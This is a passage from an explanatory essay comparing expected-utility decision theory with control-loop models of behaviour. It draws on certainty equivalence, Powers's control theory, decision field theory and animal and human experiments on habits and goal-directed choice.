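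The economists Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957, *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*) established the general result, known as *certainty equivalence*. When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, an agent that plans as if every uncertain quantity were sure to take its expected value will choose the plan that maximises expected utility. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks this at eighty levels of noise on a loop much like the thermostat. The best gain is the same at every level, while the expected cost rises with the noise.

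Under certainty equivalence, a controller still needs forecasts but can do without probabilities. As QuantEcon explains, the best rule splits into a part that forecasts and a part that acts on the forecast. If a cold front is about to take an extra degree from the room, the best thermostat counts this as another degree of error and adds an extra half degree of heat. It needs only the expected heat loss and can ignore how widely the loss might vary. According to Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, the split holds even when a decision maker wants a rule that still works if her model is somewhat wrong, and she has to change only the forecasting part.

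A plain control loop does as well as an expected-utility maximiser when the disturbances are unpredictable, the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic, and the loop has the right gain. Malinvaud (1969), in *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, called the theorem's conditions "rather specific" and proved that an approximate version holds without them if the functions involved are smooth.

Other costs can break it badly. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) contain an example that needs only slight adaptation. A driver is waiting for a passenger who will appear at kilometre 0 with probability 0.99 and at kilometre 100 with probability 0.01. The expected position is kilometre 1. The driver can wait at kilometre 0 or at kilometre 1.9, and the cost is the distance he then has to drive. If he plans for the expected position, he waits at 1.9, which is nearer to kilometre 1. His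 expected drive is then 2.86 kilometres, against 1 kilometre if he had waited at 0. (If the cost were the *square* of the distance, 1.9 would be the better place, as the theorem implies.)

Many choices between discrete options have no sensible average to plan for. The walker can't plan for a mushroom that is 80% paddy straw and 20% death cap, and if she planned for the more likely species, she would eat it. A heater that is either fully on or fully off also falls outside the theorem, even with quadratic costs. When its controller has to plan several steps ahead, the amount of noise can affect when the heater should switch.

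The theorem also fails when actions reveal how the system works. Suppose nobody knows whether a newly installed device heats or cools, so that each unit of u is equally likely to raise or lower the temperature by one degree. The expected effect is zero, so a thermostat that plans for the expected effect does nothing, and if the room is 4 degrees off target, the cost is 16 at every step for ever. But if there are no draughts, any nonzero u, however small, reveals whether the device heats or cools, and the ordinary loop can then correct the error. The expected total cost is then a little over 48, including 16 for the step spent finding out.

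The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum analysed problems of this kind in the early 1960s and called them *dual control*, because each action both steers the system and provides information about it. The nudge is worth making only for what it will reveal. A loop that responds only to the present error cannot take that into account, whatever its gain.

### When effort becomes dearer

Even an exact equivalence holds only for one set of costs. If the cost of effort rises from 2 to 6, then p becomes 3 and the best gain falls to 1/3. The thermostat keeps its gain of 0.5 because nothing inside it represents the cost of effort. Correcting an error of 4 degrees now has a total cost of 53.3, about 11% more than the 48 achievable with the best gain. This excess remains until the owner, an engineer or some second mechanism changes the setting.

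Economists met the same problem when they tried to predict the effects of new policies. QuantEcon traces it to 1962, when Leonid Hurwicz asked what someone's behaviour in one environment can reveal about how she would have behaved in another. Even a precise estimate of the rule she follows in the first environment doesn't show how that rule would change in the second. Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent concluded that, without experiments, the only way to predict the new rule is to infer the aims behind the old one and solve the agent's decision problem again for the new environment.

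The second mechanism needn't be a chooser, however. A device could read the current price of effort and compute

k = 2/(1 + √(1 + 4r))

which is 1/p written out. It would adjust to every price exactly as a maximiser would, without ever estimating what any alternative gain would cost. Someone solved the optimisation problem once, on paper, and the formula carries the solution. This is a real success for those who want to do without the decision theorist's picture, since the behaviour now changes with the owner's aims and there is still no list of options. But the device does represent one of her aims, as the number r, and few problems have a solution that fits on one line.

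### Does everything maximise something?

A cost function such as (u + 2.5x)² raises the worry that we can always find some quantity that a system's behaviour maximises. If so, we learn very little about a thermostat by calling it an expected-utility maximiser, since even a rock would qualify if we assigned it a strong enough preference for staying where it is.

In an online discussion of the could/would/should algorithm, one participant raised a version of this worry using the example of a planet. The planet "could" move differently if the bodies around it had other masses, and it does move as it "should" according to the laws of motion. Physicists can derive its orbit from an *extremal principle*, by finding the path that minimises a certain quantity, or at least one where small changes to the path don't change that quantity. In a deterministic world, neither the planet nor a person can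 do anything other than what they do. The participant couldn't see what it would mean for something *not* to be an agent.

Someone replied that the planet might want to be a whale and lack the means, since a preference can go unfulfilled and so can't be inferred from what happens. The same critic added that many different functions reach a maximum or minimum on the path the planet actually takes, and nothing marks any one of them as its preference. Another participant proposed looking inside a system for the kind of computation that makes it a chooser, which people carry out and planets don't.

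The replies seem right about planets, but the argument from many functions would also rule out the thermostat, which maximises infinitely many functions and yet has a target. Powers's test for controlled variables is a better way to tell planets from thermostats. A planet deflected by a passing star settles into a new orbit that satisfies the extremal principle as well as the old one did, and nothing brings it back, whereas a thermostat cancels the effect of a draught. The test doesn't distinguish thermostats from choosers, but examining their internal workings, as proposed, does.

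Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, instead ask which kind of description better predicts a system's behaviour. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physical workings and explaining it by beliefs and goals. A *device* description maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system nearly always takes a best action towards it. The observer starts by giving the two kinds equal probability, then uses Bayes's rule to update on how probable each made the observed behaviour.

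One test compared device and agent descriptions of a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices respond only to the last move and whatever is in the cell ahead, while each agent heads for one balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. They also favoured the agent description, by nearly 100,000 to 1, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple reactive rule would probably not have reached it.

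Whether the triangle counts as an agent depends on the observer's hypotheses. In one case, it set off towards one balloon, then turned round and went to another. The device description predicted this path better if the observer assumed that agents keep a single goal, but the agent description predicted it much better once the observer allowed for occasional changes of goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and define agency relative to an observer's prior knowledge.

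Their test rules out the planet as an agent by much the same reasoning as they apply to a falling stone. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple. The gain of 0.5 is also borderline, because a device description needs the number 0.5, an agent description needs the price 2, and neither is shorter. If the price varied from week to week and the gain changed with it, a device description would need either a new gain for each price or the formula relating the two, and the agent description would begin to have an advantage.

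The test was not meant to identify systems that choose by comparing options. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its play well. The network therefore counts as an agent in their sense, whether or not anything inside it compares moves.

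### One gain, many minds

An agent description that predicts well combines a goal with beliefs about how to reach it, but several such combinations may fit the same behaviour equally well. For example, a walker who doesn't eat a mushroom may think it is probably harmless but fear death greatly, or may think it is probably deadly and fear death less. In the grid, Orseau and colleagues fixed the agents' beliefs in advance by assuming that they knew the map, but an observer can't simply assume what a system believes outside the grid.

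The thermostat shows how exact the trade-off can be. Let b be the number of degrees by which an agent believes each unit of heat warms the room. So far b has been 1. If it can be anything between 0 and 2, a gain of 0.5 is optimal for every combination in which

r = 4 − 2b

One agent believes that b is 1 and has an effort penalty of 2. Another believes that the heater is half as strong, with b equal to 0.5, and has a penalty of 3. A third believes that b is 1.5 and has a penalty of 1. A weaker heater calls for a higher gain, and a larger effort penalty calls for a lower one. In these agents the two effects cancel, so as long as their beliefs and penalties stay the same, all three respond identically to every temperature. An observer could not tell them apart from any record of their behaviour, however long.

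The three would behave differently if they learned that b is really 1. The first would keep its gain of 0.5, the second would lower its gain to about 0.43, and the third would raise its gain to about 0.62. An ordinary thermostat wouldn't change its gain, so even this experiment would give no reason to attribute one combination of belief and desire to it rather than another.

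## Can control loops decide between goals and between gambles?

Suppose a control device can take one of two actions. The first leaves an error of 3 for certain. The second leaves an error of either 0 or 5, with equal chance. The goal of reducing error doesn't determine which one it should take. The average error is 3 for the first action and 2.5 for the second, so a device that minimises average error should gamble. The average *squared* error is 9 for the first and 12.5 for the second, so a device that minimises squared error should take the sure thing.

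The thermostat with quadratic costs did not have this problem, because the draughts added the same variance whatever action it took. Here the spread depends on the action, so the device needs a rule for how much worse an error of 5 is than an error of 3. If the cost of an error is its size raised to some power, the gamble is better than the sure thing only when the power is below about 1.36. A cost with its sign reversed is a utility, so a device that takes the action with the lowest probability-weighted average cost is maximising expected utility.

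Some rules don't average over possible outcomes. A device might compare only the worst cases, an error of 5 against an error of 3, and choose the certain 3. But it would also accept a certain error of 4.9 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of 5, or any smaller chance. No ordinary utility function produces that result. Even this device has to work out what both actions might lead to and compare them.

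### Adding gambles to a controller

In an online discussion of Powers's theory, a reader asked how a controller decides which risks are worth taking. The example was a choice between two acts, each with different probabilities of creating some number of new lives and of killing some number of people. With a utility function, this choice is arithmetic, but the reader couldn't see how to model it with control loops.

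The commentator replied that a controller could handle such choices, but only if its designer added a way to encode probability distributions and a way to look ahead. In the commentator's proposed design, a simulator takes a possible plan and produces the distribution of outcomes to expect from it. The best plan so far serves as the reference, and a simulated plan replaces it if it is better. The device keeps simulating plans until a stopping rule ends the search. The "error" is the difference between the two plans' distributions. But to tell whether the difference is an improvement, the device needs a function that ranks distributions, and the commentator accepted that a decision theorist would call this a utility function.

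This device does choose, and it differs from the textbook maximiser mainly in its timing. If no plan is clearly better, it stays with whichever came first, much as people tend to overvalue what they already own. It can also start on a mediocre plan and abandon it when a better one turns up, so it suits continuous activity better than a procedure that finishes planning before it acts. The author added that utility is the right approach when the options are easy to list and the preferences easy to write down.

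### Conflict, programs and reorganisation

Powers defined *conflict* as two control systems trying to hold the same quantity at different reference values. For example, a heater with a target of 24 degrees might run at full power below 23, while an equally powerful air conditioner in the same room, with a target of 18, runs at full power above 19. Between 19 and 23 degrees they cancel each other out. If a draught cools the room from 21 to 20, neither machine changes its output, so nothing corrects the change. A machine eases off only when the room is within a degree of its target, and the other then pushes the temperature back towards the middle.

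Powers thought people with conflicting goals behave like this. He described a man who wants to be nice but also strong and self-sufficient. When others coax him into being warm, he feels manipulated and makes a cutting remark, but if he starts to stand up for himself, he feels remorse and giggles apologetically. He achieves neither goal fully, and his behavior drifts with the circumstances.

This plausibly describes indecision, but it doesn't explain how anyone decides. A compromise between two reference values may also be worse than either. If hunger pulls the walker towards her mushroom and fear pushes her away, she could end up standing a metre from it, or eating half of it, which can still kill her if it's a death cap.

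Above the loops for sequences and relationships, Powers's layered model also has a level that controls *programs*, which are sequences with branch points. A person who wants to cross a road checks for traffic, then walks if the road is clear and waits if it isn't. The branch point determines which action follows only by testing a present perception, without estimating what either action would lead to.

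A branch point can still reproduce a maximiser's behaviour. Let H be how bad it would be for the walker to go hungry. With her other utilities as before, the expected utility of eating exceeds that of leaving the mushroom exactly when her credence in the paddy straw is above

(100 − H)/101

This threshold is about 98% when H is 1 and about 69% when she is starving and H is 30. A program that measures her hunger and her confidence, then uses this formula to check her confidence against the threshold for her hunger, would get every such case right without comparing the two acts. But the 100 in the formula is the disutility of death, and if that changed to 1,000, the program would need a new formula.

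A program could also include a step that estimates both acts and compares the results. That program would be a chooser, and perceptual control theory would contain the decision theorist's agent instead of replacing it. Since a program can carry out almost any computation, the existence of a program level doesn't favour either possibility. Powers provided little evidence about what people's programs contain.

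Reorganisation, Powers's trial-and-error process, could end a conflict by shifting one of the reference values. It can also settle gambles, but only through repeated trials, which doesn't help the walker if the first mushroom she tries is a death cap. Suppose a system keeps facing the choice between a certain error of 3 and an even chance of 0 or 5, and has a 1% chance of discarding its current habit for each unit of error it suffers. A habit of gambling then lasts 40 trials on average, and a habit of taking the sure thing lasts about 33. If the chance is instead 1% for each unit of *squared* error, gambling lasts 8 trials and the sure thing about 11. So reorganisation also contains an implicit rule for weighing errors, set by how the chance of discarding a habit depends on the size of the error.

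### Loops that feed a comparison

Some psychologists accept Powers's loops but add an explicit comparison to them. *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit* (Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt, 2010) presents the *multiple-goal pursuit model*, which was meant to explain an experiment by Schmidt and DeShon (2007). In the experiment, people wrote class schedules for the students of two fictitious colleges. They could write only one schedule at a time, and new students kept joining the queues. Participants mostly worked on the college with more students waiting, but as the deadline approached they switched to the one with fewer.

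The model has four kinds of comparator, as Ballard, Vancouver and Neal explain in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*. One compares the clock with the deadline to get the time available. Another compares progress with the goal to get the distance remaining. This distance, multiplied by the goal's importance, gives the *valence*, or how valuable it seems to work on that goal now. The same distance, multiplied by the time that each unit of progress seems to take, gives the time required. A third comparator sets the time required against the time available and produces the *expectancy*, the person's sense of how likely she is to succeed:

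expectancy = 1/(1 + exp(−γ × (time available − time required)))

Here γ is her sensitivity to time. The 2010 version calculated expectancy by subtraction, so expectancy was zero when the time available equalled the time required. The formula above, from 2016, gives 0.5 in that case. The last comparator multiplies each goal's expectancy by its valence, and the person works on the goal with the larger product.

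Suppose six students are waiting at college A and three at college B, each schedule takes a minute, both colleges matter equally, and γ is 1. (The figures are invented.)

| Time left | College | Valence | Expectancy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | A | 6 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 20 minutes | B | 3 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 4 minutes | A | 6 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 4 minutes | B | 3 | 0.73 | 2.2 |

With plenty of time, the person works on college A, which is further from its goal. Near the deadline, A looks hopeless and the person switches to B. The 2010 simulations reproduced this reversal in Schmidt and DeShon's data, and different parameter values accounted for differences between individuals.

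The model's designers call the product "expected utility", and the final comparator ranks two options by it, so the loops have not replaced the comparison. But they do explain how the value of working on a goal falls as the work gets done. In a decision table, the utilities are given, and someone would have to rewrite the table whenever those values changed.

The product is still a rough version of what decision theory recommends, because it ignores how work on one goal affects the other's chances. Ballard, Yeo and colleagues (2016), in *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals*, calculated the exact recommendation by working backwards from the deadline. In their example, a consultant has two projects. With one week left, project A needs only its report, but project B needs both its data analysis and its report, so B can't be finished in time. A project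 has a 0.8 chance of moving forward a step if she gives it priority and a 0.3 chance if she doesn't, so she can expect to complete 0.8 projects by working on A and 0.3 by working on B. Those figures give the value of that position at the end of the previous week, and the calculation then repeats for each earlier week back to the start.

The best policy is to work on the goal that is further behind if she can easily reach both, and otherwise on the one nearer completion. So someone who maximised the expected number of completed goals could show much the same reversal as the schedule writers. The reversal alone is therefore weak evidence for the loop model.

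In the experiment, 20 people made 2,556 decisions each, knowing the probabilities. They worked on the goal in the worse position less often than was optimal when they were trying to gain points, and more often when they were trying not to lose them. The researchers had predicted this from prospect theory, according to which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. The probabilities were the same in both conditions, so a model of these people needs a rule for weighing gains and losses as well as a measure of distance.

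In 2016, Ballard, Vancouver and three colleagues extended the model to cover risk and avoidance goals. According to the abstract that Ohio Forum published, people with one goal to achieve and one outcome to avoid shifted towards the avoidance goal over time, as the extended model predicted. All the effects weakened as risk increased, and the extended model explained the data better than the original.

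Different deadlines exposed a more serious fault. In the original model, a nearer deadline only lowers a person's expectancy, so it should make her less likely to work on that goal. Ballard and colleagues tested this with a simulated farm, on which participants irrigated one of two crops each week and tried to get both to 180 centimetres by the end of their growing seasons. People generally favoured the crop with the *nearer* deadline, although in the first experiment, with 48 participants, the effect weakened and then slightly reversed when that crop had furthest to grow. Across four experiments, the best of the four models that the researchers compared made valence depend on time pressure, which is the time required divided by the time available, and also discounted distant goals:

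utility = valence × expectancy/(1 + Γ × time available)

Γ sets how steeply the person discounts. The repair kept the comparison and changed only the values and discounting that enter it. The goal's importance was already an input. *The Development and Validation of a Hierarchical Multiple-Goal Pursuit Model* (2019) notes that such models had not yet included higher-level motives, such as a person's values and identity, and proposes a hierarchy of goals to include them. The importance weights would then come from a higher level, similar to Powers's approach.

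### Preference that builds up over time

Another group of psychologists kept the comparison but gave it continuous dynamics. Busemeyer and Townsend (1993), in *Decision Field Theory*, proposed that a person deliberating between two acts attends to one possible state of the world at a time, and that each thought pushes her preference towards one act or the other. For acts L and R, the equation is

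P(t) = (1 − sh) × P(t − h) + [V_R(t) − V_L(t)]

P is her current preference for R over L, h is the time one thought takes, and s determines how quickly earlier thoughts lose their influence. V_R and V_L are the values she anticipates from the two acts in whatever state she is thinking about. She takes R when P reaches a threshold θ, and L when it reaches −θ.

In the walker's case, let R be eating the mushroom and L be leaving it, and start s at zero. A thought of the paddy straw favours eating by 2, the difference between +1 and −1, and a thought of the death cap favours leaving by 99. If her attention follows her credences, 80% of her thoughts are of the paddy straw. With a threshold of 10, she eats if her first five thoughts are all of the paddy straw, which happens about 33% of the time. A single thought of the death cap before then makes her leave the mushroom. With a threshold of 50,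 she needs 25 thoughts of the paddy straw in a row, and the probability of eating falls to about 0.4%. Under plain expected utility theory, with the same table, she leaves the mushroom every time, however long she thinks.

The threshold thus explains why hasty people make more mistakes. *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002) describes how time pressure can also reverse a preference. Suppose a buyer cares most about cost, which slightly favours A, and less about quality, which strongly favours B. If she considers cost first, a low threshold leads her to choose A before she considers quality, while a higher one gives B time to overtake. The paper uses the same mechanism to explain why people usually take less time to choose the more popular of two options.

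A third option can also raise the probability of choosing one of the first two. Experimenters have found this repeatedly, although it is impossible in standard random-utility models, where each option's utility varies at random from one occasion to the next. In decision field theory, similar options inhibit each other. If C resembles A but is clearly worse, preference for C becomes negative, which reverses the effect of its inhibition and raises preference for A. B resembles neither, so it gets no such boost.

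Powers's heater and air conditioner could stay deadlocked at full power indefinitely, but a conflict in decision field theory can end. Panchal's lecture module *Decision Field Theory* describes a later stage of the theory, in which rewards and punishments weigh more heavily as a person gets closer to committing, and punishments gain weight faster. The choice between two bad options is therefore slow, but the person's attention keeps shifting, so her preference can eventually drift past a threshold.

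The theory implies that if people choose A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, they also choose A over C more than half the time. Researchers have occasionally reported exceptions, and Busemeyer and Diederich concede that the theory can't accommodate them.

Decision field theory uses values from the start. For more than two options, the second term in its equation comes from a matrix that lists the subjective value of every option on every attribute in every state. Busemeyer and Diederich give the example of three medical insurance plans, scored for cost and quality in two possible states. The weights on these scores combine the importance of an attribute with the probability of a state. Panchal reconstructs the theory in seven stages, starting with ordinary subjective expected utility. *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend,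 2001) shows that the usual weighted-average model of utility is a special case of the version for several options.

A system that works this way does choose, though it takes time and makes mistakes. There is some evidence that brains decide by this kind of accumulation, at least about what they see. According to *The Drift Diffusion Model* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, when monkeys judge which way dots are moving, neurons that control their eye movements become more active. This activity rises at a rate that depends on how many dots move together, and it reaches a constant level just before the decision.

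### The governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made decision field theory part of a larger argument about the mind. In 1995, as Tonneau recounts, he suggested that cognition resembles James Watt's governor more than a digital computer. The governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed when its load changes. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. If it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continuously influence each other. The governor has no separate steps for measuring the speed, subtracting it from a target and calculating a valve adjustment, as a computer program might, and van Gelder argued that it has no representations either.

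Van Gelder presented Busemeyer and Townsend's decision field theory as a dynamical account of choice. A digital computer would represent the options and their outcomes with symbols and calculate which option is most promising. In decision field theory, continuous quantities evolve together until one of them crosses a threshold. Whether human choice is more like the symbolic process or the continuous one is a serious empirical question, but it is separate from whether people compare options, because both processes involve comparing them.

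The governor works without comparing anything, but it has only one speed to hold and one valve to move. Its designer fixed the target through the weights and the linkage, and the governor has no way to determine whether a guaranteed error of 3 is better than an even chance of 0 or 5. Decision field theory can determine this, but it uses a table of values, which the governor lacks. One critic complained that the theory takes preferences, attention and motivation as basic and doesn't explain how a brain implements them. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to classical decision theory, which takes credences and utilities as given.

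### Competition between possible movements

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek challenges a different part of the traditional picture, the idea that the brain first decides what to do and then plans the movement. Burr's *Embodied Decisions and the Predictive Brain* describes Cisek's *affordance competition hypothesis*, where an affordance is an opportunity for action that the surroundings offer. On this hypothesis, the brain continuously specifies several possible movements at once, and these inhibit one another until one suppresses the rest. Other regions bias the competition. The prefrontal cortex supplies rules, and the basal ganglia supply predictions of reward. The decision emerges without a central executive, when enough of the system commits to one movement.

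Recordings from monkeys support part of this. A monkey saw two places it might have to reach for, but didn't know which would be correct. After the markers disappeared, activity in its dorsal premotor cortex, a region that prepares movements, continued to specify both reaches. When a later signal identified the correct one, activity for that reach strengthened and activity for the other faded. The recordings didn't fit the alternative strategy of holding both locations in some general-purpose memory and planning a movement only after the signal.

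The hypothesis also predicts that two possible reaches inhibit each other more strongly when their targets are farther apart. Reaches in nearly the same direction overlap in the motor system, so the brain can start with a weighted average of them and refine it later. Reaches in opposite directions have no useful average. So if an experimenter makes one target more attractive, the activity for reaching to the other should change most when the two are far apart.

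Movement may even influence the decision that started it. Lepora and Pezzulo (2015) describe a lion deciding which of two gazelles to chase. If it waits until it is sure, both may escape. Once it runs towards one, switching to the other becomes harder, and this alone favours staying with its first choice. The device that kept the first plan it had simulated had a similar bias, but the lion has a good reason for its bias because its new position makes switching harder. Lepora and Pezzulo built a model in which the state of the ongoing movement feeds back into deliberation. In simulated choices between two targets, it did better on speed and accuracy than a model that decides before it moves and one that prepares movements early but gets no feedback from them. It also fitted human data well.

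These findings count against a central, step-by-step decision process, but much less against the idea that the brain compares options. The monkey's brain held two options at once, and on Cisek's hypothesis, predictions of reward help determine which one wins. Burr also cites a study by Cos and colleagues (2014) in which people chose between reaches that earned the same reward. They preferred the reach that took less effort, and they predicted the effort quickly and accurately from the mechanics of their own arms. If such predictions bias the competition between options, the system is a chooser whose decision table is spread across several brain regions.

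Cisek's hypothesis explains where some of the rows in the decision table come from, which the table itself does not. The walker's hands and the objects within reach determine a small set of movements before she evaluates any of them. However, Cisek acknowledges that people also make decisions unrelated to particular movements, and that these must be abstract.

Burr wants to use predictive processing to extend the approach to such cases. By his account, Pezzulo and Cisek argued in 2016 that the competition between actions is hierarchical, and that this supports a control-theoretic view of cognition. Higher levels could then represent distant goals and bias the competition at lower levels. Burr considers an objection from Basso (2013) that a distant goal rarely specifies the steps towards it. "Make lunch" leaves open what to cook and how long to take, and "find a mate" was similarly unspecific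 in the debate with Kennaway. Burr answers that the body, the urgency of the situation, feelings such as hunger, and culture narrow the possibilities. He accepts that bodily and emotional influences don't account for every case.

Burr is also cautious about whether the brain can do without values. He rejects the view that it first computes a stable value for each option and then compares them. He considers two alternatives: that values arise during the comparison, and that there is only comparison. Signals that an outcome was better or worse than expected might allow the brain to rank policies without a separate measure of value. Yet he grants that, in a non-trivial sense, the brain still compares the expected values of predictions.

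His own example of a textbook decision shows why he has to. A commuter can take route A, which takes 24 minutes in heavy traffic and 14 in light, or route B, which takes 18 in heavy traffic and 17 in light. With a 30% chance of heavy traffic, A takes 17 minutes on average and B takes 17.3. A left turn and a right turn may well compete in her motor system at the junction, but neither takes noticeably more physical effort. If she reliably turns towards A, and starts turning towards B when the chance of heavy traffic rises to 40%, something in the competition has to depend on how long each route is likely to take.

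## What do experiments show about when animals and people compare outcomes?

A commuter who takes the faster route every morning may be comparing the two journey times or just acting out of habit. As long as the same route stays faster, nobody can tell which by watching her. Psychologists have the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the first successful use of a test that can distinguish habit from comparison.

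### The devaluation test

In the *outcome-devaluation test*, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenter then gives it free pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so it comes to dislike the pellets. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

The experimenter withholds pellets in this last stage because otherwise the rat could learn at the lever that pressing now produces something nasty, and even an automatic response would weaken. Any rat presses less once the food stops, so the experimenter compares this rat with rats that still like the pellets. If it presses less than they do, it must be connecting pressing with pellets, and pellets with its new dislike of them.

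*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the 1981 study, in which one group of rats became ill after eating pellets and another had the pellets and the illness at separate times. The first group ate fewer pellets and then pressed the lever less in the test. An engineer could run a similar test on the two chess programs, one of which scores positions while the other looks up stored moves. If she changed the value of a queen, only the first program would play differently.

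The test probes what a rat wants, whereas another procedure, the omission schedule, probes what it believes about its own actions. Under this schedule, pressing a lever delays food that would otherwise arrive by itself. Nelson (2006) reports in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* that rats that had earned 120 rewards on the lever learned to hold back from it, while rats that had earned 360 went on pressing.

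A rat can pass the devaluation test without choosing in the full sense. Powers's rat, which keeps its food supply at 2 pellets a minute, would pass. If illness lowers that reference value to zero, no error remains and the rat stops pressing, without comparing pressing with anything else. The test shows that an action depends on an expected outcome and on how much the animal wants it, but not that the animal considered several actions.

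The value that guides the rat can also be out of date. In earlier experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, rats that became ill after a single session with sucrose pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. Apparently they had to find out that they now disliked it. Other researchers found an effect without this second taste, and Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depends on how close an action is to the food.

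Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order for sucrose, either pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. In a later sucrose session, all the rats performed each action about six times a minute. Eight received lithium chloride immediately after that session, and the other eight received it six hours later, which leaves the value of sucrose intact. In a test the next day, the rats treated immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action and had no effect on the second. So rats seem to have two ways of registering that sucrose has lost its value, and the action further from the food changes only after the rat has tasted the sucrose again.

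### When pressing becomes a habit

Adams reported in 1982 that, after long training, rats can keep pressing a lever as often as before for food they have come to dislike. Some of his rats earned 100 pellets, one per press, and others earned 500. He then made half of each group dislike the pellets and tested all the rats with a lever that delivered none. Among the rats that had earned 100 pellets, those that disliked them pressed significantly less than those that didn't. Among the rats that had earned 500, the dislike made no difference. When the lever delivered pellets again, every group that disliked them pressed less, so the rats with more training had learned the dislike even though it hadn't affected their pressing in the earlier test. Psychologists call such a response a *habit*, meaning that the surroundings trigger it regardless of what its result is worth. They call an action *goal-directed*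 if it depends on the value of its result.

Overtrained rats are harder for Powers's theory to explain than the other cases, because they keep pressing a lever for pellets they dislike. If a control loop were controlling the supply of pellets, the rats should have stopped. A defender could reply that the rats now control something else, such as the feel of the lever going down, but would then have to explain why training changed what they control.

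The number of presses doesn't determine whether pressing becomes a habit. Nelson describes rats that made about 500 presses for 100 pellets. They remained sensitive to the pellets' value when Adams fitted the training into two days, but not when he spread it over ten. Rats that earned 100 pellets and received several hundred more without having to press for them also became insensitive to the pellets' value.

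Whether rats take the value of food into account also depends on the rule that links presses to food. If a lever delivers food after a certain number of presses, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much. If it delivers food for the first press after a certain time has passed, extra presses produce almost no more food. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) compared the two rules after only two further sessions of 30 pellets each. Only rats under the first rule pressed less for pellets they disliked.

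Overtraining does not always have this effect. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several responses and several foods, and even the extensively trained response stayed sensitive to changes in the food's value. Dickinson and colleagues suggested that rats trained this way keep noticing which action produces which food. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, after at least 100 sessions, rats still pressed less for alcohol when they had just drunk it, though individuals varied. Long training therefore produces habits under some conditions, perhaps when the animal has stopped learning from the results of its presses.

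### The two-step task

A person who keeps choosing what paid off last time often does just as well as one who plans. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a game that distinguishes the two strategies. On each of 201 trials, 17 people first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. On the second screen they chose between two more symbols, each with a slowly changing chance of winning money, so they had to keep learning.

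Suppose symbol A leads to a green screen 70% of the time and to a blue one otherwise, while B leads to blue 70% of the time and to green otherwise. A player chooses A, lands on blue, and wins. A *model-free* learner, which strengthens whatever was followed by reward, becomes more likely to choose A. A *model-based* learner uses what it knows about which symbol leads where. Suppose it had estimated the chance of winning at 0.4 on both screens and now raises its estimate for blue to 0.6. Then A is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 and B is worth 0.54, so the win makes it more likely to choose B.

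| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeats | Repeats |
| Usual screen, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare screen, win | Repeats | Switches |
| Rare screen, no win | Switches | Repeats |

(The entries mean "becomes more likely to".) The real players showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, and this effect was reliable in 14 of the 17 players. The effect also depended on whether the screen was the usual one, and this dependence was reliable in 10 players. Seven players reliably showed both patterns. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two learners' estimates, the median weight was 61% for the model-free learner and 39% for the model-based one.

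The researchers had expected brain activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with reward, to reflect only the model-free learner. It reflected both learners, and it reflected the model-based one more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based. This is evidence against the idea that the two learners are isolated systems that take turns.

The task is better evidence of comparison than lever pressing is, because a win changed how the player rated an option they hadn't taken. But even the model-free learner makes a comparison, since it keeps a number for each symbol and favours the symbol with the larger number. It doesn't represent where a symbol leads, so the number only summarises past rewards.

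Later simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that a player who plans does no better in the original task than one who repeats what worked. If planning takes any effort, it isn't worth doing in that task, so a low model-based weight may show good judgement about when to plan. Researchers have since built versions that reward planning more, and *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) analyses data from both the original task and a newer version. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) again found a mixture of planning and repetition, this time in people with alcohol use disorder, and the balance between the two didn't vary with the severity of the disorder.

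### Habits that would not form

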